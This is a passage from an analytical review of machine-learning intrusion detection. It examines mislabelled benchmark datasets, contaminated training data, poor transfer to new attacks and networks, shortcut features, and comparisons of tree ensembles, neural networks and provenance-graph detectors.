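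Whether the "attempted" flows were mislabelled depends on the detector. Engelen and colleagues chose their labels for detectors that score each flow separately. In that setting, a failed connection to a botnet's controller looks like any other failed connection. But if a detector analyses many flows together, repeated attempts to reach the same controller may be good evidence of an infection, and removing the attack labels would discard that evidence.

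Relabelling cannot repair an attack that went wrong when the dataset's makers staged it. One denial-of-service tool, Hulk, accounts for 41% of the original attack flows. It was supposed to tie up the web server by keeping connections open, but because of an error, the version the makers used sent requests asking the server to close them. A detector trained on these flows learns to recognise the faulty version of the attack.

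### Errors in the recording, and in other datasets

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks without an attack label. A duplicated packet raises a flow's packet count, and a packet in the wrong order changes the time gaps between packets. Both errors can distort the flow's features even if its label is right.

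Liu and colleagues, who made the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 that Campos used, also found errors in the dataset's 2018 successor. To correct both datasets, they repaired the packet recordings and sorted the packets before rebuilding the flows. They also had to work out the original labelling rules from the data, because nobody had published them. They recommend that anyone who releases a dataset also release its labelling code.

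Such repairs can greatly change a dataset's size. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) lists 3.1 million flows for the original CIC-IDS2017, 2.1 million for the version by Liu and colleagues and 1.8 million for LYCOS-IDS2017, another corrected version. For the 2018 dataset, the correction increased the number of flows from 16.2 million to 63.2 million. A percentage of mislabelled flows therefore means little without the name of the version and the software that built the flows.

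Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets, and their survey suggests that others have problems like those in CIC-IDS2017. They explain that dataset makers commonly assign labels by time and address, which makes errors likely. For example, an infected computer still exchanges routine messages with its neighbours, so not everything it sends is malicious. The survey also describes missing values, duplicate records and features that are always zero, which the documentation often doesn't mention. Researchers have found wrong labels in UNSW-NB15 too.

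The overall rate of mislabelling is unknown because researchers have not yet examined the newest datasets closely. Heavy use of CIC-IDS2017 is probably one reason its faults are so well documented, so a dataset with no reported errors isn't necessarily cleaner.

### Attacks hidden in normal data

An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone, which avoids the shortage of attack examples. But somebody has to make sure that the traffic is normal. Researchers can use a recording from before the attacks began. To test Kitsune, for instance, Saad and colleagues trained it on packets from the Monday of CIC-IDS2017, a day with no attacks.

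Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that nobody can be completely sure real traffic is harmless, because it may contain attacks that went unnoticed. Attackers may also add malicious traffic so that the detector learns to accept it.

An autoencoder trained on contaminated data also learns to reproduce the attacks, because training reduces the total error over all the examples and the attacks aren't labelled. Suppose an autoencoder has two inputs and a middle layer so narrow that it can preserve only one of them. In harmless flows, the first input varies, with an average square of 1, and the second is always 0. In attack flows, the first is 0 and the second is 5. If the autoencoder preserves the first input, each attack adds 5², or 25, to the total error. If it preserves the second, each harmless flow adds 1 on average.

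| Hidden attacks in 100 flows | Total error if it preserves the first input | Total error if it preserves the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 97 |
| 5 | 125 | 95 |

With three hidden attacks, training preserves the first input, and attacks still stand out. With five, it preserves the second input instead, so the autoencoder reproduces attacks perfectly and harmless flows badly, the opposite of what the designer wanted. A real autoencoder has a wider middle layer and can learn to reproduce both kinds of traffic, so its performance is likely to decline more gradually.

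Contamination can also make the alarm threshold too high. In the first section's example, the threshold was 0.18, which is 1.5 times the largest training error, and the invented attack's error of 0.29 exceeded it. A single attack with the same error in the training data would have raised the threshold to 0.44, and the detector would have missed the invented attack.

### Testing the effect of contamination

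Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, measured this effect on six existing neural-network anomaly detectors. They added attacks to the training data until these made up 5%, 8% or 12% of it, and repeated each test 20 times. The table gives the average F1 for attacks, in percent, on the original CIC-IDS2018 data. The last two rows show modified detectors they propose as a remedy.

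| Detector | No hidden attacks | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 60.2 | 42.2 | 28.3 | 23.4 |
| DAGMM | 41.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 15.9 |
| NeuTraLAD | 61.7 | 49.1 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| ALAD | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| DSEBM | 32.9 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| DUAD | 57.3 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 43.3 |
| Autoencoder with remedy | 63.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| DUAD with remedy | 67.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 43.7 |

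The ordinary autoencoder lost more than half its F1 score at 12% contamination. DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with an estimate of how common each kind of example is, also did badly, because the attacks hidden in the training data made attacks seem more common. DSEBM's score hardly changed, but this stability is of little use because DSEBM was the worst of the eight detectors on clean data.

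DUAD was the most robust of the existing detectors that worked reasonably well on clean data. It is an autoencoder that periodically sorts its training data into clusters and keeps only the compact ones, on the assumption that attacks vary more than normal traffic. This removes some hidden attacks, but repeated clustering is slow on large datasets. The filtering could also remove harmless activity that is rare and varied, which might cause false alarms.

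### A penalty for unusual examples

The remedy that Nkashama and colleagues propose changes what the autoencoder tries to minimise. Write x for the input, x̂ for the reconstruction and z for the values in the middle layer. The new loss is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that grows with the distance between z and a learned centre, c. Harmless flows are the majority, so the centre should settle near them. Suppose that reproducing a hidden attack well would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.5, but would require middle-layer values at a distance of 3 from the centre. With λ at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.1 × 3², or 0.9, which is more than the reduction in error. The total loss would be lower if the attack stayed badly reconstructed, so the attack would still stand out.

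The formula does not guarantee this result, because an autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its middle-layer values, then enlarge them again when it reconstructs the input. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well the remedy works.

At 12% contamination, the remedy raised the ordinary autoencoder's F1 from 23.4% to 42.0%, which is still 21 points below the same model's score on clean data. It helped DUAD on clean data but made almost no difference at 12% contamination.

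The remedy's measured benefit depends greatly on the dataset. On KDD Cup 1999, the older dataset from which NSL-KDD derives, 12% contamination reduced the ordinary autoencoder's F1 from 93.8% to 69.9%, while the modified version's F1 fell only from 94.7% to 93.3%. Most attacks in that dataset are easy to tell from normal traffic. In the 2018 data, some attacks, such as infiltration, overlap with normal traffic, so pulling normal examples towards a centre pulls some attacks there too.

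Losses in practice could be larger than in these tests. Nkashama and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the test data to find the threshold with the best F1 for each model. An organisation without labelled attacks can't do this, and if it sets the threshold from contaminated training data, the threshold may be far too high.

On the other hand, 5% to 12% is heavy contamination. In Axelsson's example of a small site, only 0.002% of records were malicious. Contamination that heavy is still possible because some attacks produce many flows. The labelled port scan in CIC-IDS2017 makes up 5.6% of the original dataset, and Thursday's unlabelled scan makes up almost 3% of the traffic labelled harmless. An autoencoder trained on all the "harmless" flows in that dataset would have learned to accept port scans.

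## Does a detector recognise new attacks, later traffic and other computer networks?

A detector will meet traffic that differs from its training data, even if that data is plentiful and correctly labelled. Attackers adopt new methods, an organisation's traffic changes, and a company may install a detector trained on another network. Researchers often call success in any of these situations "generalisation", but each one needs a different test.

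| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | Every attack type except one | The missing type and harmless traffic |
| Later traffic | Earlier traffic from one computer network | Later traffic from the same computer network |
| Transfer | Traffic from one computer network | Traffic from another |

All of these tests keep the detector's weights fixed after training, so training a new detector on a second dataset doesn't count as one. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, trained three neural networks to sort flows from CIC-IDS2018 into harmless traffic and two kinds of denial-of-service attack, with an accuracy of 99.84%. They then trained three more, with an extra layer, on UNSW-NB15 and reached 95.30%. They call this "cross-dataset generalization", but they report no test of a trained neural network on the other dataset. Their results show that similar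 designs can learn both datasets when labelled attacks from both are available. A company without labelled attacks of its own can't tell from these results how well a detector trained elsewhere would work.

### Attack types missing from training

Bouke and colleagues trained LightGBM and a random forest, each with three sets of features, on CIC-IDS2017 data that excluded botnet traffic and infiltration. When tested on those two attack types, all six detectors missed all 159 attack flows. Their weighted F1 was still between 0.974 and 0.998, because the test also included 182,177 harmless flows.

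The zero is less conclusive than it looks, because many of the missed flows may contain nothing that a detector could recognise. All but two of the 159 flows came from the botnet, and the researchers seem to have used the dataset's original labels, under which about two-thirds of the botnet flows were failed connections.

Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, ran a broader test with neural networks that classify individual packets. The models received the first 1,500 bytes of each packet's payload and a few header fields, but no addresses. The researchers left each of the 14 attack types in CIC-IDS2017 out of training in turn and measured how many of its packets the detector flagged. These are some of the results for a convolutional neural network:

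| Attack type | Test packets | Detection rate, type included in training | Detection rate, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a website | 7,200 | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Port scan | 208 | 98.6% | 80.6% |
| Hulk (denial of service) | 373,670 | 100.0% | 75.3% |
| Distributed denial of service | 110,080 | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Slowloris (denial of service) | 11,796 | 100.0% | 17.4% |
| Botnet | 1,292 | 94.2% | 9.5% |
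| Infiltration | 14,932 | 99.5% | 7.8% |
| Password guessing on a file server | 17,961 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Password guessing on a remote login service | 45,123 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Heartbleed | 10,090 | 44.2% | 0.02% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 1% for new attacks, but only three of the 14 types had a rate that low. The rate seems to depend on how closely a new attack's packets resemble those of known attacks, not on the attacker's goal. The same tool, Patator, guessed passwords on both the file server and the remote login service. When the researchers left one of these attacks out of training and kept the other, the detector found only 0.3% of the missing attack's packets. The remote login service encrypts its traffic and the file server doesn't, so the packets have little in common. The detector found a larger share of the packets from password guessing on a website,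 probably because other web attacks remained in training.

The 80.6% for port scans is much weaker evidence, and is little guide to how well the detector would recognise a scan. Matejek and colleagues dropped packets without a payload, and a scanner's probes usually have none, so only 417 port-scan packets remained in the whole dataset.

Cannady's hope that a neural network would recognise variants of known attacks therefore has some support. Detection scores are close to zero, however, for attacks that look different from the known ones at the packet level, even if they use the same tool.

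### Traffic from a later day

Bouke and colleagues also trained their tree ensembles on the Monday to Thursday traffic in CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the Friday traffic. The table shows the share of attack flows that each detector found.

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow features | 8.2% | 27.9% |
| Entropy features | 18.6% | 0.02% |
| Both | 8.1% | 28.1% |

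The best detector missed 72% of the attack flows but flagged only 0.06% of the harmless ones. The random forest that used only entropy features flagged 2.4% of the harmless flows and almost no attacks.

However, these figures don't isolate the effect of time. Friday's attacks were mostly a port scan and a distributed denial-of-service attack, and the earlier days contained few labelled examples like them. Thursday's mislabelled port scan may also have trained the models not to flag scans.

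Zaro's split by time kept every type of traffic in both the training and test data, and every model tested on it still found more than 96% of the later attack flows. A delay of a few days therefore seems to matter much less than a change in the attacks. But CIC-IDS2017 covers only one week, so neither test shows how a detector would perform after a year of software updates and new staff. A better test would repeat the same attacks on the same computer network months later.

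### When attack scores fall below the threshold

To find out when the detectors failed, Bouke and colleagues replayed all 703,000 Friday flows in order through LightGBM, with its weights and threshold fixed. They divided the day into 20 windows of about 35,000 flows. Attacks made up 46% to 99% of the traffic in six consecutive windows. In those windows, the detection rate never exceeded 0.5%, but the models that used ordinary flow features had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.96. In the next six windows, the same models detected 10% to 25% of attack flows, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.98.

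AUC can be high when the detection rate is low, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose attacks in the training data score about 0.9, harmless flows score about 0.02, and the threshold is 0.5. Friday's attacks share only a few traits with the earlier ones, so they score about 0.2, while harmless flows still score about 0.02. Every attack ranks above every harmless flow, so the AUC is 1. The detection rate is 0 because no attack reaches the threshold, although a threshold of 0.1 would catch them all.

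The scores in this example are also badly calibrated. A calibrated score of 0.2 would mean that one in five flows with that score is an attack, but here all of them are. Any detector that compares a score with a threshold, including a neural network, can fail like this.

One remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the scores or the threshold to suit current traffic. Bouke and colleagues tried the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate on the training data. For the model with both sets of features, this threshold was 0.705, higher than the original 0.5, and the detection rate stayed at 8.1%. Later attacks had lower scores, and this fall could not be predicted from the training data.

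An operator could instead set the threshold from recent traffic, for example at the score that only 1% of harmless flows exceed. This requires no labelled attacks, but it works only if nearly all the recent traffic is harmless. If the operator used traffic from the flood, where at least 46% of flows were attacks, flagging the top 1% would catch at most about 2% of the attack flows.

A better threshold also can't fix scores that separate attacks from harmless flows only fairly well. If the scores of attacks and harmless flows follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.86 gives a detection rate of about 21% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Detecting 90% of attacks would mean flagging about 40% of harmless flows. Real scores follow other distributions, so the actual trade-off could be better or worse.

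However, an operator doesn't need an alarm for every flow in a flood. With 16,000 attack flows in a window, even a detection rate of 0.5% would produce 80 alarms. The detection rate can therefore understate a detector's usefulness against a large attack, although it is much more informative for an attack of only a few flows.

### Moving to another computer network

Detectors trained on one computer network have consistently performed poorly on another. Even when attackers used largely the same tools, the best of Campos's tree ensembles missed almost a third of attack flows. Bouke and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets using only entropy features. LightGBM trained on the 2017 data detected 6.4% of the attack flows in the 2018 data, with an AUC of 0.530, close to guessing. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, it detected 49.0% of attack flows but also flagged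 19.1% of harmless ones.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) compared a decision tree with three neural networks small enough to run on industrial devices. They trained all four on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from a test installation of smart and industrial devices, then tested them on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 smart devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control system.

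The datasets record different features, so the researchers could use only those the datasets had in common. This gave 16 inputs: four for TCP flags (markers that show, for example, whether a packet opens or closes a connection), eight for broad categories of port and four for the protocol. The exception was WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which has no TCP flags, so the researchers entered zeros, as if no flag had ever been set.

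All four models had an F1 of about 0.97 on new traffic from Edge-IIoTset. F1 fell to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 when those datasets kept their natural mix of traffic. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and detection rates.

| Model | Gotham: detection rate | Gotham: false alarm rate | WUSTL: detection rate | WUSTL: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
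| Decision tree | 56.7% | 56% | 97.6% | 99% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 58.2% | 36% | 74.3% | 99% |
| Convolutional neural network | 45.5% | 39% | 72.6% | 98% |
| Long short-term memory | 61.2% | 34% | 66.5% | 99% |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the models flagged nearly all harmless traffic as attacks. The decision tree detected 97.6% of attacks, but a detector that flagged everything would have detected 100%. The neural networks were worse than guessing, because they flagged a larger share of harmless traffic than of attacks. On Gotham, the neural networks were slightly better than guessing, while the decision tree was not.

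The mix of traffic in a test can hide a failure like this. In tests that Hakim and colleagues call balanced, the decision tree's F1 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 was 0.530 instead of 0.134. Their figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of that sample, compared with 7.3% in the natural mix. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of attacks, which gives 0.54 and 0.14 for the two samples. The tree did no better than this in either test, so its higher score came entirely from the larger share of attacks.

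Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, found much the same with simpler models. They used UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, which contains traffic from smart and industrial devices. Logistic regression works like the single neuron in the first section, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if they were all independent. In the tests of transfer between datasets, all the models used the seven features that the datasets share: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets sent in each direction. The false alarm rates are again calculated from the paper's other figures.

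| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest | 38.1% | 38.1% | 62% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 77.8% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Naive Bayes | 25.9% | 5.4% | 2% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 39.5% | 52.7% | 84% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 38.2% | 46.5% | 76% |
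| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Naive Bayes | 36.6% | 3.0% | 4% |

Logistic regression reached 77.8% accuracy when tested on TON_IoT, but only because it flagged almost everything and about 78% of the records in that dataset are attacks. The random forest flagged a larger share of harmless records than of attacks, whichever dataset it was trained on. Some of the patterns it had learned as signs of an attack in one dataset seem to have been signs of harmless traffic in the other.

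When trained and tested on the same dataset, the random forest reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT, but in those tests it could use all the available features. Hossain and colleagues give no same-dataset result for the seven shared features alone, so some of the drop may come from losing the other features. They also turned protocols and services into numbers without saying whether both datasets used the same numbering. If not, the same protocol could have had different numbers in training and testing.

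Matejek and colleagues tested larger neural networks on packets from UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, accuracy was between 40% and 52% on test sets in which half the packets were attacks. Models trained on the 2015 data flagged 82% of the harmless packets from 2017. Models trained on the 2017 data flagged at most 11% of the packets of each attack type from 2015.

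The researchers suspect that encryption is part of the reason. Firefox loaded about 30% of web pages over encrypted connections in early 2015 and 60% in 2017, so a model trained on the older data had seen little harmless encrypted traffic. Their test therefore measures the effects of both a different network and two and a half years of change.

### Shortcuts

A detector can also fail on other data because it has learned a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in one dataset but isn't part of the attack. The time-to-live value in UNSW-NB15 is an example. The sending computer gives each packet a starting value, often 64, 128 or 255, and each router on the way subtracts one. Suppose a test network's attack machine starts its packets at 255 and its ordinary machines start theirs at 64. A model can then separate the classes perfectly by flagging any value above 200, but it will miss an attacker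 whose computer starts at 64.

The sender's time-to-live value alone gives an AUC of 0.989 in UNSW-NB15. Bouke and colleagues examined how LightGBM had classified one attack in that dataset. The time-to-live value multiplied the model's odds of an attack by about 1,000, and a feature that combines this value with the state of the connection multiplied them by about 400,000.

A shortcut can look like good evidence. Islam and Saha's system uses a language model to explain its alarms, and the model's instructions describe a time-to-live value of 245 as "elevated and irregular" and a possible sign of forged packets. But a packet that starts at 255 and passes through ten routers also arrives with a value of 245, so an analyst who read the explanation might trust the alarm more for a bad reason.

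Removing suspicious features helps only if the detector can't use other features as shortcuts. Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories because earlier detectors had relied on particular ports. Port categories were still the five most important inputs for both models they examined, a decision tree and a feed-forward neural network. The decision tree's most important input was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

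The neural networks that Matejek and colleagues trained may also have made errors because of port numbers. One input shows whether a packet uses port 443, which usually carries encrypted web traffic, or port 444. All of the roughly 660 packets with these ports in UNSW-NB15 were attacks, whereas CIC-IDS2017 has about 10 million harmless packets with them. A model trained on UNSW-NB15 could have learned to treat encrypted web traffic as hostile, though the researchers didn't test this.

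Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, argue that shortcuts are especially likely when a model judges single packets by properties such as size or time. Each packet in a SYN flood is an ordinary request to open a connection. The flood is an attack because of the number of requests and the sender's failure to complete the connections. A model that receives one packet at a time can't measure either, so if it still scores well, it is probably relying on another cue.

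They demonstrated this with a decision tree that used only the size of each packet. It classified every packet correctly in cross-validation on one recording of a flood attack on smart devices, and did the same on another recording with similar packet sizes. On a recording with different sizes, its accuracy was 3.2%, because it put every packet in the same class. On the Mirai recording that Mirsky and colleagues used to test Kitsune, a packet's timestamp alone gave 99.7% accuracy because the attack began partway through, but the same rule would be useless on traffic from any other day.

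Their argument applies less to detectors that read payloads, because a single packet can contain a malicious command. To recognise an attack made up of many ordinary packets, a detector needs features that describe several packets together.

### Retraining on local traffic

When a detector transfers poorly, the most direct response is to retrain it on the network where it will be used. Hakim and colleagues tested this on Gotham, keeping half of a sample for testing and using between 1% and 25% of the other half to update their models.

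The results varied greatly by model. With 2,961 new examples, the long short-term memory model's F1 rose to 0.585, about twice its original level, but with 14,805 it was only 0.429. The decision tree didn't improve until it had 14,805 examples, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward neural network's F1 rose only slightly, from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network's didn't improve.

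This doesn't show that decision trees adapt better than neural networks, because the researchers retrained the tree on all of its original data plus the new examples, but trained the neural networks further on the new examples alone, at a tenth of the original learning rate. Mixing old and new data might have helped the neural networks too. It might also have preserved their ability to detect the earlier attacks, which the experiment didn't measure.

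Local retraining also needs labelled attacks, which a new site may not have. The 2,961 examples probably included about 300 attack examples. They came from the same recordings as the test data, so the models may have learned from parts of the same attacks they were tested on. An organisation that retrained on last month's attacks would have to detect later ones, which is harder.

### Detectors that abstain

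A detector could instead pass unfamiliar traffic to an analyst without classifying it. The simplest method is to abstain when the score is uncertain, for example close to 0.5, but this can miss unfamiliar traffic because a neural network can give very confident scores to inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and its training inputs were all between 0 and 1. Its scores for those inputs ranged from 0.27 to 0.73. An input of 5 gives a total of 9 and a score of 0.9999, although training included no inputs above 1.

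Matejek and colleagues left password guessing on the remote login service out of a transformer's training data, then tried to use the transformer's confidence to separate these packets from familiar ones. The AUC was 0.19, so in about four out of five comparisons between a new attack packet and a familiar one, the transformer was more confident about the new attack.

Their system, SAFE-NID, examines the values inside the neural network instead of its final score. After training the transformer, they fit a second model, called a normalizing flow (unrelated to traffic flows), to the values that familiar packets produce in one of the transformer's layers. This model uses a chain of reversible calculations to turn those values into a bell-shaped distribution, so SAFE-NID can calculate how likely any new set of values is. If a packet's values are very unlikely, SAFE-NID treats the packet as unfamiliar.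 It uses separate normalizing flows for packets that the transformer classifies as harmless and those it classifies as attacks.

The table shows the share of packets from each new attack that the detectors set aside when they also set aside 5% of familiar packets.

| New attack | Transformer's confidence | SAFE-NID | Same method with a feed-forward neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a file server | 0.2% | 100% | 6.9% |
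| Password guessing on a remote login service | 0.2% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Infiltration | 3.4% | 77.9% | 30.4% |

This is a large improvement in detecting attacks that the ordinary classifier almost always missed. But the researchers report these results for only three of the 14 attack types, and the table shows the layer that worked best for each detector. An operator couldn't choose the layer this way without examples of the new attack.

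Setting aside 5% of familiar traffic also gives analysts many harmless packets to check. In the file server test, it meant about 1.46 million familiar packets for 17,961 packets of the new attack, or about 81 familiar packets for each attack packet. Analysts could group packets from the same connection, and a stricter threshold would set aside fewer, but the paper gives results only for rates of 5% and 15%.

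Unfamiliar traffic isn't necessarily hostile. Matejek and colleagues trained SAFE-NID on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on packets from CIC-IDS2017, half of which were harmless. It set aside 73% of the packets as unfamiliar. This is a useful warning that the detector no longer suits the traffic, but analysts can't examine most of a network's packets by hand.

The method also depends on a slow classifier. The transformer takes about 2,400 microseconds to classify a packet, compared with 145 for the feed-forward neural network. Checking whether the packet is familiar takes only about 40. If it handled packets one at a time, SAFE-NID could process about 400 a second, or roughly 5 megabits per second of full-size packets. Matejek and colleagues suggest reserving it for sensitive machines, such as email servers, and using a faster detector elsewhere.

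## Do neural networks detect more than simpler methods?

A slow detector such as SAFE-NID is worthwhile only if it catches attacks that a faster method would miss. Two results from earlier sections give some reason to doubt that neural networks do this. A rule that counted packets beat Kitsune on Kitsune's own recording, and DeepWeave's neural network needed rules to beat a random forest when labelled attacks were scarce.

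### Seven models on the same flow records

Bouke and colleagues compared four tree ensembles with three neural networks on the four datasets from their noise test. The tree ensembles were a random forest and three gradient boosting programs: LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. The neural networks were a plain feed-forward network, TabNet, which is designed for tabular data, and FT-Transformer, which treats each feature as an item in a sequence. All seven models used the same features, training flows and test flows.

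The best tree ensemble beat the best neural network on every dataset, by 0.5 to 1.2 points of weighted F1. Weighted F1 can hide missed attacks, so the table gives each model's detection rate, followed by its false alarm rate.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Feed-forward neural network | TabNet | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 98.9% / 1.47% | 97.6% / 5.50% | 97.6% / 3.37% | 98.0% / 1.91% |
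| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.8% / 0.10% | 88.7% / 4.16% | 93.2% / 1.36% | 99.7% / 0.95% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 43.8% / 14.07% | 21.4% / 3.70% | 22.0% / 0.88% | 38.2% / 12.04% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.9% / 0.73% | 61.3% / 3.10% | 95.2% / 0.91% | 100% / 1.32% |

Detectors with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. On CIC-IDS2017, FT-Transformer's F1 was only 0.7 points below LightGBM's, but it raised more than nine times as many false alarms. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack, about half of LightGBM's alarms would be real, compared with one in ten of FT-Transformer's. A higher threshold for FT-Transformer might close some of this gap.

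FT-Transformer's best result was on UNSW-NB15, where it detected every attack flow. CatBoost missed about 20 of the 14,810 attack flows but raised about 300 fewer false alarms, so neither was clearly better. A single time-to-live value almost separates the classes in this dataset, so FT-Transformer's perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it would detect attacks in harder traffic.

The feed-forward neural network detected 61% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15, while XGBoost detected 96%. Attacks make up only 7% of the flows, but neither model's training gave them extra weight, so the lack of weighting alone doesn't explain the gap. Preprocessing may be part of the reason. The steps that Bouke and colleagues list for all seven models fill in missing values and clip extreme ones, but don't rescale the features, which a plain neural network usually needs and tree-based models like XGBoost don't.

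The comparison used random splits, which probably inflated every model's scores. But in the stricter tests by Zaro and by Roy and Minu, described earlier, no neural network outperformed the simpler methods either.

Tree ensembles also run quickly. On a single processor core, LightGBM and the random forest took 9 to 37 microseconds per flow, including calculating the entropy features, or at least 27,000 flows per second. Bouke and colleagues say that FT-Transformer needed more computation to train, but they didn't time the neural networks.

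### Why summary features suit trees

Many flow features are heavily skewed. Most flows carry a few thousand bytes, while a few carry tens of millions. Suppose a designer divides each byte count by the largest in the dataset, 100 million. A flow of 500 bytes becomes 0.000005 and one of 5,000 bytes becomes 0.00005. A neuron would need a weight of about 22,000 for this difference to change its total by 1, and with that weight the largest flow would add about 22,000 to the total.

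A decision tree can separate the two flows by testing whether the count is above 2,000. The tree uses only the order of the values, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't affect the available splits. A designer can give a neural network much of the same benefit by taking logarithms first. On a base-10 logarithmic scale divided by its maximum of 8, the two flows become 0.34 and 0.46, and a weight of 8 is enough to separate them.

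Summarising a flow also discards information that a neural network might have used. If the gaps between packets are 1, 1, 1 and 9 seconds in one flow and 9, 1, 1 and 1 in another, both flows have the same average gap and standard deviation, so no model can recover the order from those two numbers. Bouke and colleagues suggest that this loss helps explain the trees' lead, but they didn't test the idea.

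### How neural networks score a provenance graph

Provenance graphs keep more evidence. They record activity inside a computer, with a node for each process, file and network connection and a link for each event between two of them. If a web server starts a program that reads a password file and later contacts an unknown address, the graph connects these events even if they happen hours apart.

Most recent detectors of this kind learn only from normal activity. Orthrus and Velox, for example, learn to predict the type of each event from descriptions of the two nodes involved. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that a web server will read a certain file, a 9% chance that it will write to it and a 1% chance that it will execute it. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual event, so the error is 0.1 if the server reads the file and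 4.6 if it executes it. Each node's score is the largest error among its events, and the detector raises an alarm if that score exceeds the highest score from a separate period of harmless activity.

The two systems differ in how they describe a node. Orthrus uses a graph neural network, which draws on neighbouring nodes and earlier events. Velox applies a much simpler calculation to the node's own attributes, such as its name and path. A third system, Magic, also uses a graph neural network, but it scores a node by how far its description is from those of normal nodes.

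Velox is a small neural network from a 2025 comparison by Bilot and colleagues. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Velox matched or beat more complex systems on many datasets. Its success is therefore evidence against complexity, but not against neural networks in general.

### A list of familiar programs

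Guerra and colleagues also tested an allowlist, which uses no neural network. It records every program name and path seen during training and flags any process that isn't on the list. They compared it with Velox, Orthrus, Magic and their own larger design, Theseus, which combines a graph neural network with a transformer.

The data came from four recordings of staged attacks that DARPA published in 2018. The researchers trained each learned detector five times and set its threshold using only harmless activity. For each recording, the table shows the average F1 for attack processes and the share of descriptive fields, such as file paths and command lines, that were filled in.

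| Dataset | Fields filled in | Allowlist | Best of Velox, Orthrus and Magic | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four datasets, but on Cadets and FiveDirections this lead means little because every method did badly. Its precision and F1 imply that it found only about 1% of the attack processes in Cadets. On Theia it found about 60%, and 18% of its alarms were correct.

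The best evidence for the larger neural network, Theseus, also comes from Theia. There, 60% of its alarms were correct, and its false alarm rate was 0.01%, compared with 0.24% for the allowlist. It also ranked attack processes much higher than the other learned detectors did. Its average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked processes are attacks, was 0.55, while theirs was at most 0.09. Lowering its threshold to 60% of the original raised its F1 to 0.62, more than twice the allowlist's, but the researchers found that threshold by looking at the test results, so an operator couldn't have known to choose it.

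Theseus's advantage also depended on the extra weight that its reference version gives to the service a connection reaches. With the standard weighting, average precision on Theia fell to 0.42, and the correlation between its alarms and the true labels fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Theseus still ranked processes better than competing methods, but almost none of its alarms at the fixed threshold were useful.

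Guerra and colleagues suggest that a complex model needs detailed descriptions. In FiveDirections, for example, only 3% of processes have a recorded command line. But Theia also differs from the other recordings in its attacks and background activity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions. The allowlist also has a gap, because it would miss an intruder who uses only programs already installed on the machine.

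### Scores that came from the evaluation

Some of the high scores for neural networks on provenance graphs came from how researchers calculated them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited the code of nine detectors. One detector, ThreaTrace, scored 93.8% precision on Cadets, but only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own developers had labelled as attacks, which is a precision of 0.7%.

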